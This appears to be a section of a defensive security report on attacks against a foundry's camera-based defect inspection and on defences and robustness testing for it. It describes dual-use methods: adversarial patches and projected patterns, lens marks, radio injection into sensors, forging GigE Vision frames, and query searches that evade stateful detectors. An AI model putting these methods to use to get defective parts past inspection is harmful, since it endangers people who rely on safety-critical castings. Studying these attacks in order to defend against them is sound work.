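In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences on a common test. They used 13 attacks against 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, then added these to pictures of people to produce 94,000 images. The table shows average precision for detecting people, on a scale from 0 to 100, for five of the defences.

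| Defence | What it does | Average precision | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Uses a generative model to find regions unlike clean pictures | 76.5 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | Finds regions with unusual information content | 76.1 | About 30 s |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a trained detector | 75.9 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | Smooths regions where brightness varies sharply | 71.6 | 0.83 s |
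| SAC | Outlines patches with a trained network and removes them | 60.9 | 0.04 s |

PAD would be far too slow for the foundry line, which has three seconds per casting.

For their physical trial, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 kinds of patch and photographed them with an iPhone at five light levels, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, and at angles from −90° to 90°. LGS and NAPGuard effectively removed the patches. PAD did worse than many other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and mask them out. The trial produced 540 frames, or 18 per patch, so there can be only a few frames for each combination of light, distance and angle.

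The attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light. The defences did worst within 30° of head-on, with average precision 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. An inspection camera typically looks straight at a part from close by, which helps the attacker, although its bright lamp weakens the attack.

The physical trial doesn't show that LGS and NAPGuard would withstand an attacker who prepares for them. Zheng and colleagues also tested digital attacks tailored to each defence, and many defences failed. An attacker can easily bypass LGS by making the patch smoother. PAD resisted these attacks well, partly because its large segmentation model makes useful gradients hard to calculate.

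Zhang, Hu and colleagues beat nine defences with one printed shirt and pair of trousers (*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, 2025). The detector missed the wearer in 96% of frames without a defence, and in more than 64% with any of the nine, including LGS and NAPGuard. The test used only two wearers, but success rates that high against nine defences are strong evidence that a defence's good results on small patches don't carry over to large ones. In a separate digital test, making a patch's sides 50% longer removed the benefit of one defence.

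These defences could cause escapes if a plant put them in front of an inspection model. LGS smooths regions of sharp contrast, and a crack is often such a region. Diffusion models that clean pictures have the same problem, as the previous section described. Sending a part with a suspicious region to a person would be safer than erasing the region and inspecting the rest.

### Projected light

An attacker can project a pattern onto a part without touching it, but needs a line of sight and a target that stays still. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes how background light, the object's reflectance and the projector's own response can turn a calculated pattern into a completely different one. The researchers compensated for these effects before projecting the pattern, and tried the method on a real stop sign.

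Biton and colleagues instead designed the pattern on the object itself. Their system projects a pattern, photographs the result, adjusts the pattern and repeats. This avoids the losses from printing and lets the optimisation account for the effects of the lamp and surface. The table gives the confidence of one detector, YOLOv3. For two lenses, it gives the higher of the two scores.

| Object | Printed patch, one lens | Projected, one lens | Projected, two lenses |
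|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Model car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The effect of projection depended heavily on the surface. Against another detector, it reduced confidence to zero for white, light grey and yellow cups, but by only about 45% for orange and blue ones. Projection would probably work poorly on a dark iron casting. Changing the room light between 100 and 400 lux made no clear difference, but inspection lamps may be much brighter. The attack on the model car worked best at 1.5 metres, but beyond that distance the detector missed the car even without a pattern, so it may already have been unreliable at 1.5 metres.

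On a moving line, the attacker would have to tune the pattern on a similar casting beforehand. At the Bosch station, where the needle turns between pictures, the projector might need up to 18 patterns, each shown at the right moment.

### Marks on the lens

Someone who can reach the camera for a minute can mark its lens and affect every later picture. The attack in *The Translucent Patch* (2020) uses eight coloured shapes printed on a transparent sheet to try to hide one class of object while the detector still finds the others. The researchers tested it with a camera pointed at a screen. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) describes a small patch for the lens, designed with a search method called particle swarm optimisation.

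A similar sheet might hide one type of defect while the station still catches the rest, which would make the attack hard to notice. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The camera's view is fixed, so a mark on the lens appears in the same place in every picture and is fairly easy to find. Averaging a day's 28,800 pictures mostly removes the slight differences between castings but leaves the mark. Comparing that average with one from a day when the lens was known to be clean should reveal both attacks and ordinary dirt.

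### Radio interference with the sensor

The cable between an image sensor and its processor can act as an antenna. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) transmitted radio signals at a small camera's cable, using 1 to 5 watts from 5 to 20 centimetres away, and produced noisy dots and coloured strips in the picture. At those distances, the attacker must get close to the cable or hide a transmitter near it, but doesn't have to open the camera or see the part.

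Standard shielding, filtering and grounding against accidental interference aren't enough to stop deliberate attacks, because earlier studies disrupted devices that complied with interference rules. In some of those studies, the accuracy of vision models fell by more than half. The visible effects are crude, and making a single crack disappear from an image would take much finer control than the simple sine wave used here. For now, false rejects and stoppages seem more likely than an attacker getting a chosen defect past inspection.

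Authenticating the video doesn't help against electromagnetic signal injection. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, note that the interference alters the picture before conventional digital integrity checks apply, so a damaged picture would arrive with a valid signature.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues detect the interference with optically black pixels, which many sensors already have along the edge. A cover keeps light off these pixels, so their values should stay near a stable baseline whatever the camera sees. If a black pixel exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm. For an attack that disturbs r rows, the chance of escaping detection is:

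( N(θ − δ) )ʳ

N(x) is the probability that ordinary noise stays at or below x, θ is the threshold, and δ is the amount by which the attack raises the black pixels. The formula assumes the rows are independent. If each row had a 90% chance of staying below the threshold, an attack on 50 rows would go unnoticed about 0.5% of the time.

In tests, the method reached an AUROC of up to 99.6%. At the threshold where the rates of misses and false alarms were equal, the lowest error rate was 2.7%. That would mean about 780 false alarms a day on the foundry line, so a plant would need to raise the threshold or require several suspicious frames in a row before sounding an alarm. It would also need a camera that outputs the values of its black pixels.

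### Replaced frames over GigE Vision

An intruder on the camera's network can send false images to the computer without changing the scene. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, did this to a test car over GigE Vision, the Ethernet camera standard that many factory cameras also use. They wanted the car's software to detect a stop sign or a red light that wasn't there. They assumed that the intruder already controlled another device on the network and could intercept traffic between the camera and the computer.

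GigE Vision sends each frame uncompressed, row by row, in numbered packets. The test camera's frames took 263 packets, each holding between four and five rows. The standard doesn't require the receiver to check that frame and packet numbers increase in order. Peri and Wool built a tool with three attacks:

- **Full frame:** The tool tells the camera to stop, sends fake frames and restarts the camera.
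- **Stripe:** It sends fake packets for some of the rows, numbered like the real ones, so that they arrive first.
- **Patch:** It copies a stripe from the previous real frame, pastes a small sign into it and sends it the same way.

The first experiment tested seven simple detectors on a full-frame attack that repeated one picture. A check of fixed camera settings detected nothing, because the attack tool had copied those settings. The check of frame numbers missed the start of the attack and gave a false alarm when the network lost a packet. The timestamp check detected the start and the end. A test for identical consecutive frames detected the entire attack, but an intruder can evade it by varying the picture.

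They then measured error rates for two detectors that compare consecutive frames. One compares colour distributions, and the other tracks small features.

| Injected content | Colour comparison | Feature tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Full frame | Low error rates | Low error rates |
| Stripe | Acceptable | Very poor |
| Patch, public driving videos | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |

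On 10,000 pairs of frames from the test car, the colour comparison made no errors when the fake frame showed a stop sign. When the fake frame showed the red light, the miss rate fell below 1% only when the false-alarm rate exceeded 5%, which would mean over 1,400 false alarms a day on the foundry line. The comparison could still detect a stop-sign patch in the test car's own videos, but less accurately than it detected a stripe.

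Both detectors look for sudden changes, so they would probably do worse in a factory. If an intruder replaces the picture of a cracked casting with last week's picture of a good one, the new frame looks much like the frames around it. The plant could catch an exact replay by comparing each frame's hash with those of all earlier frames, but the intruder could evade this check by changing a single pixel.

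Peri and Wool's better defence changes the width of each frame at random by a few pixels and checks that the next frame has the requested width. The attack tool always sent fake frames at full width. With b random bits per frame, the predicted chance of catching one of them is:

(1 − 1/2ᵇ)²

The square is there because commands can arrive late, so the check accepts either of the last two requested widths.

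| Possible widths | Predicted detection | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 17% |
| 4 | 56% | 43% |
| 8 | 77% | 73% |

With eight widths, the longest run of fake frames to get past the defence would have been four frames, or 0.2 seconds at 20 frames per second. A car needs to detect the stop sign for about 2.6 seconds to stop, so Peri and Wool regard the defence as very effective. On the foundry line, however, four frames could be four bad castings. The defence would still be useful there as an alarm, since an intruder who kept forging frames would soon trigger it.

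The defence works against stripes and patches by distorting the picture. If the fake rows have the wrong width, the sign smears diagonally and changes colour, and the car's software usually fails to recognise it. In a factory, an anomaly detector would probably reject the distorted picture, so the bad casting wouldn't pass.

An intruder who can also read the commands sent to the camera can prepare one fake for each width and defeat the defence entirely. Peri and Wool also assumed that an attacker has no time to edit the current frame. This assumption is reasonable for a car camera that sends a frame every 50 milliseconds, but less so for a production-line camera that takes one picture every three seconds.

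### Protections for each route

| Route | Main protections | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern on a part | Second sensor, human check of foreign material | A disguised repair that fools both |
| Projected light | Enclosed station, controlled lighting | A light source hidden inside |
| Mark on the lens | Locked enclosure, comparison of average pictures | A mark added since the last comparison |
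| Radio interference | Distance from the cable, black-pixel check | Interference too weak to trigger the check |
| Replaced or replayed frames | Separate network, authenticated video | Frames altered inside the camera or the inspection computer |

An enclosure protects against projected light better than a bright lamp does. If a patch of metal appears at brightness 200 and a projector supplies just 5% of its light, the projector can change the patch's brightness by about 10 steps, more than the 8-step budget in many of the digital attacks. An opaque cover blocks the projector's light, and a lock also protects the lens and the cable, but neither protects against a pattern that is already on the part when it arrives.

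Peri and Wool assumed that the attacker had compromised a device on the same Ethernet network as the camera. Separating the camera network from the rest of the plant denies an attacker that access. But the inspection computer often has a second connection to the plant network, and an intruder who controls that computer can change pictures after they arrive.

With authenticated video, the camera adds a code to each frame, calculated from a secret key, the picture and the trigger number. An intruder who replaces a picture could recompute a plain hash sent over the same network, but can't calculate a valid code without the key. A replayed picture also fails the check, because its code belongs to an earlier trigger. Peri and Wool suggest standard encrypted connections, TLS or IPsec, but consider them much more complex to introduce than their own defence.

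Weaker checks can also achieve high detection rates. In *Hardware-Assisted Security Enhancements for an FPGA-ARM Embedded Vision System in IoT Applications*, Sledevič and Andriukaitis (2026) built checks into the hardware that receives images from an industrial camera. The system detected 100% of replayed frames (0.2% false alarms) and 99.98% of altered frames (0.1% false alarms). It still ran at 100 frames per second, and the additions used 1.6% of the chip's logic.

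But the "replays" reused old frame numbers, and the alterations were random bit flips. An intruder who renumbers the frames, as Peri and Wool's tool did, could get past the number check, and anyone can recompute the checksum because it uses no key. The design's optional authenticated encryption would be the real protection, but these tests didn't measure it. The system does use a secret key to check commands, and it rejected every forged command that lacked a valid code.

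The value of a second sensor depends on how the system combines the results. Peri and Wool argue that extra sensors don't protect a car from a fake stop sign, because the car brakes if any one sensor is confident. Likewise, if an inspection station rejects a part whenever any sensor finds a defect, a second sensor doesn't protect against false rejects. It does make escapes harder to cause, as the Bosch station's many views do.

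Two similar sensors side by side add only some protection. In Biton and colleagues' tests, the second lens raised the detector's confidence in the cup from 0.15 to 0.53, still well below its normal level. Sensors that work differently should be harder to fool together, but only if both can detect the defect. The print inspection in *ISP-AD* (2025) needs three kinds of lighting to show all its defects, because a defect's visibility depends strongly on its type and the lighting. If a defect shows up under only one kind of lighting, the attacker needs to falsify only that image.

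## Detecting a search for images that fool the model

An attacker who sees only a model's answers can't compute its gradient, but can find an image that fools it by trial and error. The attacker submits an image, changes it slightly, checks whether the answer is closer to the desired one, and repeats. This leaves many near-identical images in the query record, and since 2019 researchers have built detectors that look for them. These detectors are harder to use on a production line, where images of good parts also look nearly identical.

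### How the search works

If the model returns a score, an attacker can add a faint random pattern to a picture of a cracked casting and note how much the score changes. The average of many such patterns, weighted by how much each one lowered the score, approximates the negative gradient, the direction in which the score falls fastest. The attacker changes the picture slightly in that direction and repeats the process from the new picture.

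If the model returns only "pass" or "reject", the attacker can start from a picture of a good casting, which passes, and blend it into the picture of the cracked one. Ten rounds of halving locate the border between the two results to within a thousandth of the distance between the pictures. Testing small random changes around that point shows which way the border runs. The attacker then moves along the border and blends again, so the picture looks more and more like the cracked casting but still passes.

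In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran six search methods of these kinds. On an ImageNet classifier, the fastest method needed an average of 346 queries for each image that fooled the model, and the slowest needed about 15,400. At the foundry line's pace of one image every three seconds, each search would take between 17 minutes and 13 hours. Object detectors are vulnerable too. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) attacked detectors that revealed only the position and label of each box.

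The queries look alike because the random patterns have to be faint and the final picture has to resemble the original. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a label-only method that by default makes 200 queries around one picture before each step. The changes are about a thousandth of the brightness range, or a quarter of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a station that accepts only whole-number values would round them away. But the method still worked reasonably well with much larger changes.

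Unlike someone searching for an image that fools a model, someone copying the model spreads queries over many different pictures, because a near-duplicate adds little to the substitute's training. Similarity detectors can still catch the early copying attacks that altered old queries in small steps. They miss searches that attackers run on privately held devices. They also miss pictures designed on a substitute model, because these need few or no queries to the target model.

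### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Stateful detection judges a query by comparing it with earlier queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner built the first stateful detector for searches for images that fool a model. A small network turns each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. The detector then measures the average distance from the new query to the 50 nearest stored queries from the same account, and raises an alarm if that distance is below a threshold. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the classifier's training pictures.

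The detector was tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier against two search methods. One needed an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms, and the other needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both set off an alarm about every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate because the detector needs 50 neighbours to raise an alarm and starts afresh after each one. The searches still succeeded every time. The defence was meant to make searching expensive by closing the account after each alarm, so that an attacker would need hundreds of new accounts. This does not suit a factory camera, which has only one account, because closing it would stop the production line.

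Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, replaced the network with a much cheaper fingerprint that covers all accounts together. Their detector works as follows:

1. Sort each pixel's brightness into bins 50 steps wide, which removes most faint changes.
2. Slide a window of 20 or 50 consecutive pixel values across the picture and compute a cryptographic hash of each window, with a secret value mixed in.
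3. Keep the 50 numerically highest hashes as the fingerprint.
4. Raise an alarm if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any one stored query.

Changing one pixel affects only the few windows that contain it, so similar pictures share most of their hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, each fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, and the foundry line produces 46 megabytes of fingerprints a day.

Blacklight caught all five search methods on four classifiers, usually within seven queries, though the slowest-moving search took up to 48 on average. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures. When it rejected every flagged query, no search succeeded within 100,000 queries. But its detection rate seems to depend on the details of the attack. Li, Shan and colleagues report that it flagged 95% of the queries from one method, the Boundary Attack, on ImageNet, while Li, Zhang and colleagues found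 only 3%. In the later test, the attack could aim for any wrong label instead of a chosen one, which may explain part of the gap.

*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) has since reported that attacks adapted to the detector defeat Blacklight and a similar system, PIHA, with success rates of 71% to 100%.

### Looking at the changes between queries

Park and colleagues' own detector, GWAD, examines how the queries change instead of how similar they are. It subtracts each picture from the next and measures the angle between successive changes:

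similarity = cos( angle between xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ₋₂ and xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ )

Suppose an attacker adds three random patterns, u₁, u₂ and u₃, to the same picture. The picture cancels out, leaving the changes u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Random patterns with thousands of pixels are almost perpendicular to one another and have almost the same length L. The two changes share only u₂, with opposite signs, so the similarity is about:

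−L² / (√2·L × √2·L) = −0.5

The values peaked at −0.5 and ±1 for one common search method and at −0.71 for another, but were widely scattered for ordinary photographs. GWAD collects the last 256 values in a histogram, and a small neural network classifies the histogram as an attack or normal use. GWAD detected each of six attack methods at least 99.4% of the time. Its false alarm rate was zero on CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.03% on ImageNet pictures.

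For the same reason, normal production could trigger false alarms. If pictures of good castings differ mainly by random sensor noise, the casting cancels out just as the attacker's picture does, and the similarity is again about −0.5. Differences in position and surface would spread out the similarity values, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Testing whether scores depend on earlier ones

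Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, combine a similarity check with a test for trends in the model's scores. Each query in a search depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to follow a trend. Harmless pictures may also look alike, but Lee and colleagues assume that the scores for these pictures vary independently.

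The first phase resembles Blacklight, with extra randomness in the rounding to make the fingerprint harder to manipulate. It groups similar queries, and once a group has at least 15, the second phase applies the Ljung–Box test to their scores. If the test looks only at neighbouring scores, its statistic is:

Q = n(n + 2) · ρ² / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of scores and ρ is the correlation between each score and the next. The full test adds similar terms for scores further apart. With 15 scores and a correlation of 0.6, Q is 6.6, and independent scores would give a value that high only about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, Q is 0.7, which independent scores would often exceed. Lee and colleagues raise an alarm when independent scores would give a Q as high as the one observed less than 2.5% of the time.

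They mixed the first 50 queries of each search with 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 stills from camera footage. The table shows averages over five search methods.

| Detector | True positives, CIFAR-10 | False positives, CIFAR-10 | True positives, ImageNet | False positives, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
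| Lee and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Lee and colleagues summarise the results as a true positive rate of up to 1.00 and a false positive rate of at most 0.06, compared with a false positive rate of 0.42 for the earlier method, Blacklight, with its standard settings. The 0.06 is an average, and the rate for one search method was 0.09. Tuning Blacklight removed its false positives, but it then missed almost half of the attack queries on ImageNet.

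The paper also defines the rates in two ways, so it is unclear what they measure. In one place, the false positive rate is the share of harmless queries that the detector flags. In another, the two rates are the shares of flagged queries that were harmless and malicious. Those shares would have to add up to 1, but the published figures don't. If the first definition is right, a rate of 0.06 would mean about 1,700 flagged castings a day on the foundry line.

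A second test is easier to interpret. For each dataset, Lee and colleagues gave the detectors 100 attacks and 300 harmless sequences, each 50 queries long. The harmless sequences were 100 of random pictures, 100 of noisy copies of one picture, and 100 of successive camera stills. Their own detector flagged every attack and none of the harmless sequences. Blacklight with standard settings also flagged every attack, but it flagged all 100 camera sequences in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 in the ImageNet test.

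### When every good part looks alike

Li, Shan and colleagues designed Blacklight on the assumption that ordinary pictures are rarely as similar to one another as the queries in an attacker's search. The assumption holds for a cloud service that receives photographs of many different subjects, but a camera that photographs 28,800 castings a day in the same position under the same lamp could constantly produce ordinary pictures that are just as similar.

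How often it would fail depends on the picture. If two pictures have the same hashes in 70% of their windows, their fingerprints will share about 35 of 50 hashes, well above the alarm threshold of 25. A plain background makes this likely, and Li, Shan and colleagues had to use longer windows for handwritten digits because of the large black areas around the digits. A rough cast surface that fills the frame would cause fewer matches, since a window's hash changes whenever one of its pixels moves into another bin.

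None of these teams tested a detector on pictures from a production line. The closest evidence comes from harmless video frames:

| Harmless pictures | Blacklight | PIHA | Newer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film frames showing heads (Park and colleagues) | 25.5% | 26.2% | 18.0% (GWAD) |
| Frames from videos of faces (Li, Zhang and colleagues) | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.2% (QPA) |

At these rates, Blacklight would flag between 7,300 and 9,100 castings a day on the foundry line, GWAD about 5,200, and QPA about 66.

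QPA, a detector by Li, Zhang and colleagues, links each query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough. A search produces one large, tightly linked group, while harmless queries form small, scattered groups. The test used 100 videos at a time, so the frames could form many separate groups. Harmless images of one type of casting might all join a single group, so the 0.2% result on faces is weak evidence of how QPA would perform on castings.

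Lee and colleagues' second phase looks more promising because it doesn't need the pictures to differ. But if all castings count as similar, the detector will test their scores all day. The foundry line produces 1,920 blocks of 15 scores a day, and a threshold of 2.5% would give about 48 false alarms even if the scores were independent. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce these to about one a month and would still catch a search within 45 queries, provided each of its blocks triggered an alarm.

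Real scores probably aren't independent. Suppose castings from two moulds alternate on the belt and one mould gives slightly higher scores. The scores then zigzag, and a correlation of −0.6 sets off the test just as +0.6 does, because the formula squares it. The plant could subtract each mould's usual score first, but it would also need to watch for similar patterns from lamps, shifts and batches of metal. Running a few weeks of ordinary production records through the detector would show how many false alarms remain.

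Another untested option is to subtract an image of an average good casting before computing the fingerprint. This leaves the individual casting's surface grain and any cracks, which differ from part to part but recur in every query of a search.

Authenticated video, described earlier, would avoid much of the problem, because an intruder's first altered picture would fail the check, however similar the castings are. Similarity detectors seem more useful to a cloud provider that can't verify where its customers' pictures come from.

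### The limit on comparing pictures

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on what a detector can achieve by comparing pictures in pairs:

detection rate ≤ F( K · M / (β · (1 − a)) )

M is the average distance between two ordinary pictures, β is the typical size of the attacker's random change to a pixel, and a is the false-alarm rate. K measures how unevenly the fingerprint stretches distances, and equals 1 if it stretches them all equally. F(r) is the probability that a random pattern, with each pixel's value drawn from a standard normal distribution, has length at most r. For a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels, F jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 when r is about 224, the square root of the number of pixels.

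In an invented example, two good castings typically differ by 3 brightness steps per pixel, so M is 672 (3 × 224), and K is 1. If the attacker's random changes are 1 step per pixel, r is at least 672 and the detection rate can be almost 100%. If they are 5 steps, r is only 134 at a low false-alarm rate, and the detector can catch almost nothing. To raise r to 224, the plant would have to accept false alarms on about 40% of comparisons between good castings. Unrelated photographs might differ by 70 steps per pixel, so the limit would hardly matter for them.

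A plant can do better with a fingerprint that has a higher K. Larger random changes also make the attacker's estimate of the gradient less accurate. The theorem doesn't cover detectors that use the order of the queries or their scores, which is a good reason to prefer them where parts look alike.

### What to do when an alarm sounds

Li, Shan and colleagues say an online service can respond by banning the account, returning misleading answers, or rejecting the flagged queries. They chose rejection because it works even if the attacker has many accounts, and a false alarm causes honest users little trouble. In a factory, each rejected query leaves a casting without a verdict, so the controller should send that casting to a holding area instead of passing it by default. Misleading answers would also risk passing bad castings.

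After an alarm, staff should first copy the pictures, scores, times and controller log to another machine, before any automatic deletion. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest that a service can clear an account's stored queries after an alarm, which saves space but destroys the record an investigator needs. Keeping only the fingerprints isn't enough, because nobody can turn a one-way hash back into the picture the attacker submitted. The plant should also keep the fingerprints in the detector, because the finished deceptive picture may arrive days later and will resemble the queries that produced it.

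Next, the plant should hold the affected parts. Lee and colleagues' detector took an average of 20 queries to identify a search on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The foundry makes that many castings in one to just over two minutes. The search may have started earlier without triggering the alarm, so it would be safer to hold at least the previous hour's 1,200 castings and everything made since. If other stations run the same model, their recent output needs checking too, because the same picture may fool them.

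The re-inspection should use a different method, such as a person with a gauge, an X-ray, or dye that seeps into cracks. Running the stored pictures through the same model again would repeat any mistake the altered images caused. If the intruder changed only the image files, the crack is still visible on the casting.

Re-inspection also helps show whether the alarm was real. With the error rates assumed earlier, an hour's production should contain about 0.4 bad castings that the station passed, and three or more would turn up by chance less than 1% of the time. Finding three would justify stopping the line, even if the cause was a dirty lens. Finding none wouldn't prove the alarm false, because an attacker may still be searching or may be saving the finished picture for a later shipment.

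## What robustness testing should cover

A robustness test exposes an inspection station to ordinary changes and deliberate attacks under controlled conditions, then compares its errors with limits the plant set beforehand. No test can cover every attack, but without testing, a plant can only guess how long an intruder would need to get a bad part through.

### Which errors do the most harm

Suppose the foundry line's castings are brake calipers. Stains on them are harmless. Pores in a sealing surface would let fluid leak, but a later pressure test would catch most of them. A crack in the load-bearing section could cause a crash, so the plant classifies such cracks as critical and sets a strict limit on their escape rate.

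With the error rates assumed earlier, the line wrongly rejects about 1,430 good castings a day, and re-checking them at 30 seconds each takes about 12 hours of work. If a re-check costs $1 and an average non-critical escape costs $500, the day's nine escapes cost about $4,500 and the re-checks about $1,430. A stricter threshold that halved the escapes and doubled the false rejects would save about $800 a day.

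### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, but a station runs at only one. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the car-parts maker Valeo and the chip company Intel, uses a measure closer to what a plant needs. This measure, PG2, is the share of good parts that pass when the threshold is set so that 2% of bad parts escape.

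On VAD, a set of 5,000 pictures of a real product with more than 20 types of defect, PatchCore had an AUROC of 88.0% but a PG2 of 16.5%. At that PG2, a foundry line would reject about 23,800 good castings a day. Another detector, MMR, had a slightly lower AUROC (87.6%) but a higher PG2 (27.6%), so it would be the better choice at the escape rate used for PG2.

A high AUROC can also hide a group of defects that the detector often misses. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, tested a recent detector that reached 99.7% on MVTec AD. They set a threshold two standard deviations above the average score of good pictures. Among the 250 pictures with the smallest defects, only 63.6% scored above it. (They seem to have used one threshold for all 15 products, which a plant wouldn't do.)

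Finding the PG2 threshold requires pictures of known bad parts, which a new line may not have. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold using only pictures of good parts. It takes the 95th percentile of the values in those pictures' defect maps and multiplies it by a constant of about 1.3 to 1.5. On sheet metal, the detector scored 93% on a ranking measure similar to AUROC, but its F1 score was only 60%. F1 combines the share of flagged pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that are flagged. In one picture, the detector found a scratch, but a poor threshold cut off part of it.

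The foundry should therefore fix the threshold and software version before the test, and count escapes and false rejects for each type of defect.

### A test plan for the foundry line

The limits in this table are examples, and another plant would choose its own. A "step" is one brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Layer | Access assumed | Budget | Sample | Measure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
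| Ordinary variation | None | The range measured on the line, plus a margin | 300 castings with critical cracks and 1,000 good ones, in each condition | Escapes and false rejects | No escapes, at most 70 false rejects |
| White-box attack | Parameters, threshold, defences, every pixel | 2, 4 and 8 steps per pixel | 300 bad castings | Escape rate at each budget | No worse than the previous version |
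| Attack from a substitute | 10,000 labelled answers, bought castings | 8 steps, one submission per casting | 300 bad castings | Escapes | At most 8 |
| Search under a query limit | Answers through the normal interface | 1,000 queries per casting | 60 bad castings | Searches that succeed before an alarm | None |
| Printed patterns and light | Handling parts, or standing near the station | Ten patterns, one projector | 60 bad castings | Castings that escape in any run | None |
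| Replaced frames | Write access to the camera network, no key | Full frames, stripes, patches and replays | 300 forgeries of each kind | Forgeries accepted | None |
| Monitors | Knowledge of how they work | The attacks above, mixed with normal traffic | 30 days of production and 60 staged attacks | Missed attacks, false alarms, time until staff hold the parts | None missed, at most four false alarms, ten minutes |

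The white-box row has no fixed limit because ordinary detectors fail almost completely under such attacks. A limit of 1% would rule out nearly every model on the market. The result is still useful, because a plant whose model fails at changes of two steps per pixel depends heavily on keeping intruders away from its images.

The test in the first row may be the hardest to pass, even though it involves no attacker. If the station missed 3% of critical cracks, the average rate assumed for all defects, it would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of catching all 300. The plant might have to add a second inspection method for the load-bearing section.

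### Ordinary variation

The foundry can spend a month recording the brightness, sharpness and position of castings in its pictures, then test at the extremes it observed and slightly beyond them. Engineers can dim the lamp, defocus the lens, move the fixture a few millimetres, and run castings from a new mould or batch of metal. To imitate ageing, they can fit an old lamp and a camera that has spent years on the line.

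Changing the real scene is a better way to test robustness than altering stored images. Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) argue in *Robust AD* that artificial changes often miss the complexity of real ones. They built the RobustAD benchmark from photos of real objects taken under controlled changes. On its circuit boards, PatchCore's AUROC fell from 96% in the original conditions to 74% when the daylight changed, 67% when the boards moved and 47% when shadows fell on them. An enclosed station would avoid changes in daylight, but a worn fixture could still let parts move.

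Each condition needs its own limit because the benchmark's summary measure, Average Relative Drop, can hide a large drop under a single condition. On metal parts, PatchCore's average drop was only 4 points, but one change of background caused a 13-point drop, while a change of lighting raised its AUROC by 9 points.

Baitieva and colleagues tested detectors on artificially altered images from three datasets. The alterations, listed in the supplement to *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), included blur, noise, shadows, and brightness from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original. PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 91.6% to 74.4%, while RD4AD's fell from 90.7% to 48.6%. The detectors' similar scores on unaltered images did not show how differently they would handle altered ones.

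Engineers can easily test artificial changes every night, but they shouldn't train the model on the same changes. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) warns that this leaks the test into the training. The station may then do well on artificial blur and still fail when somebody bumps the lens.

The other main benchmark, MVTec AD 2, has more than 8,000 pictures of eight kinds of product, including sheet metal and transparent vials. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025), in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, designed it because leading detectors were often less than a point apart on older benchmarks. The table uses AU-PRO, which measures how much of each defective area a detector marks while it wrongly marks at most 5% of the good pixels. Liang and Osorio Rivera compiled these published results for two detectors at two picture sizes:

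| Detector | Picture size | Same light as in training | Mixed light |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 256 × 256 | 28.8% | 26.0% |
| EfficientAD | 256 × 256 | 30.8% | 19.2% |
| PatchCore | 512 × 512 | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| EfficientAD | 512 × 512 | 40.0% | 25.3% |

At each size, the two detectors were within two points of each other in familiar light, but PatchCore was 7 to 10 points ahead in mixed light.

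Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. The detector that reached 99.7% on MVTec AD had an AUROC of only 63.4% on MVTec AD 2, mainly because the products and defects are harder. Changes in light explain little of the gap, since the detector scored 68.2% even in regular light and underexposure lowered this by only about 4 points. *SPARC* (2026) makes a similar point about AeBAD-S, a set of aircraft engine blade pictures on which PatchCore scores 71.0%. Baitieva and colleagues got 71.9% on such pictures without drift, and 70.3% when the background, light or camera angle changed.

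Robustness tests should also vary the background. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced only the backgrounds of MVTec AD pictures, which lowered popular detectors' scores by 1.7 to 16 points and sometimes changed which one was best. A new conveyor belt could therefore affect the foundry's model even if the castings stay the same.

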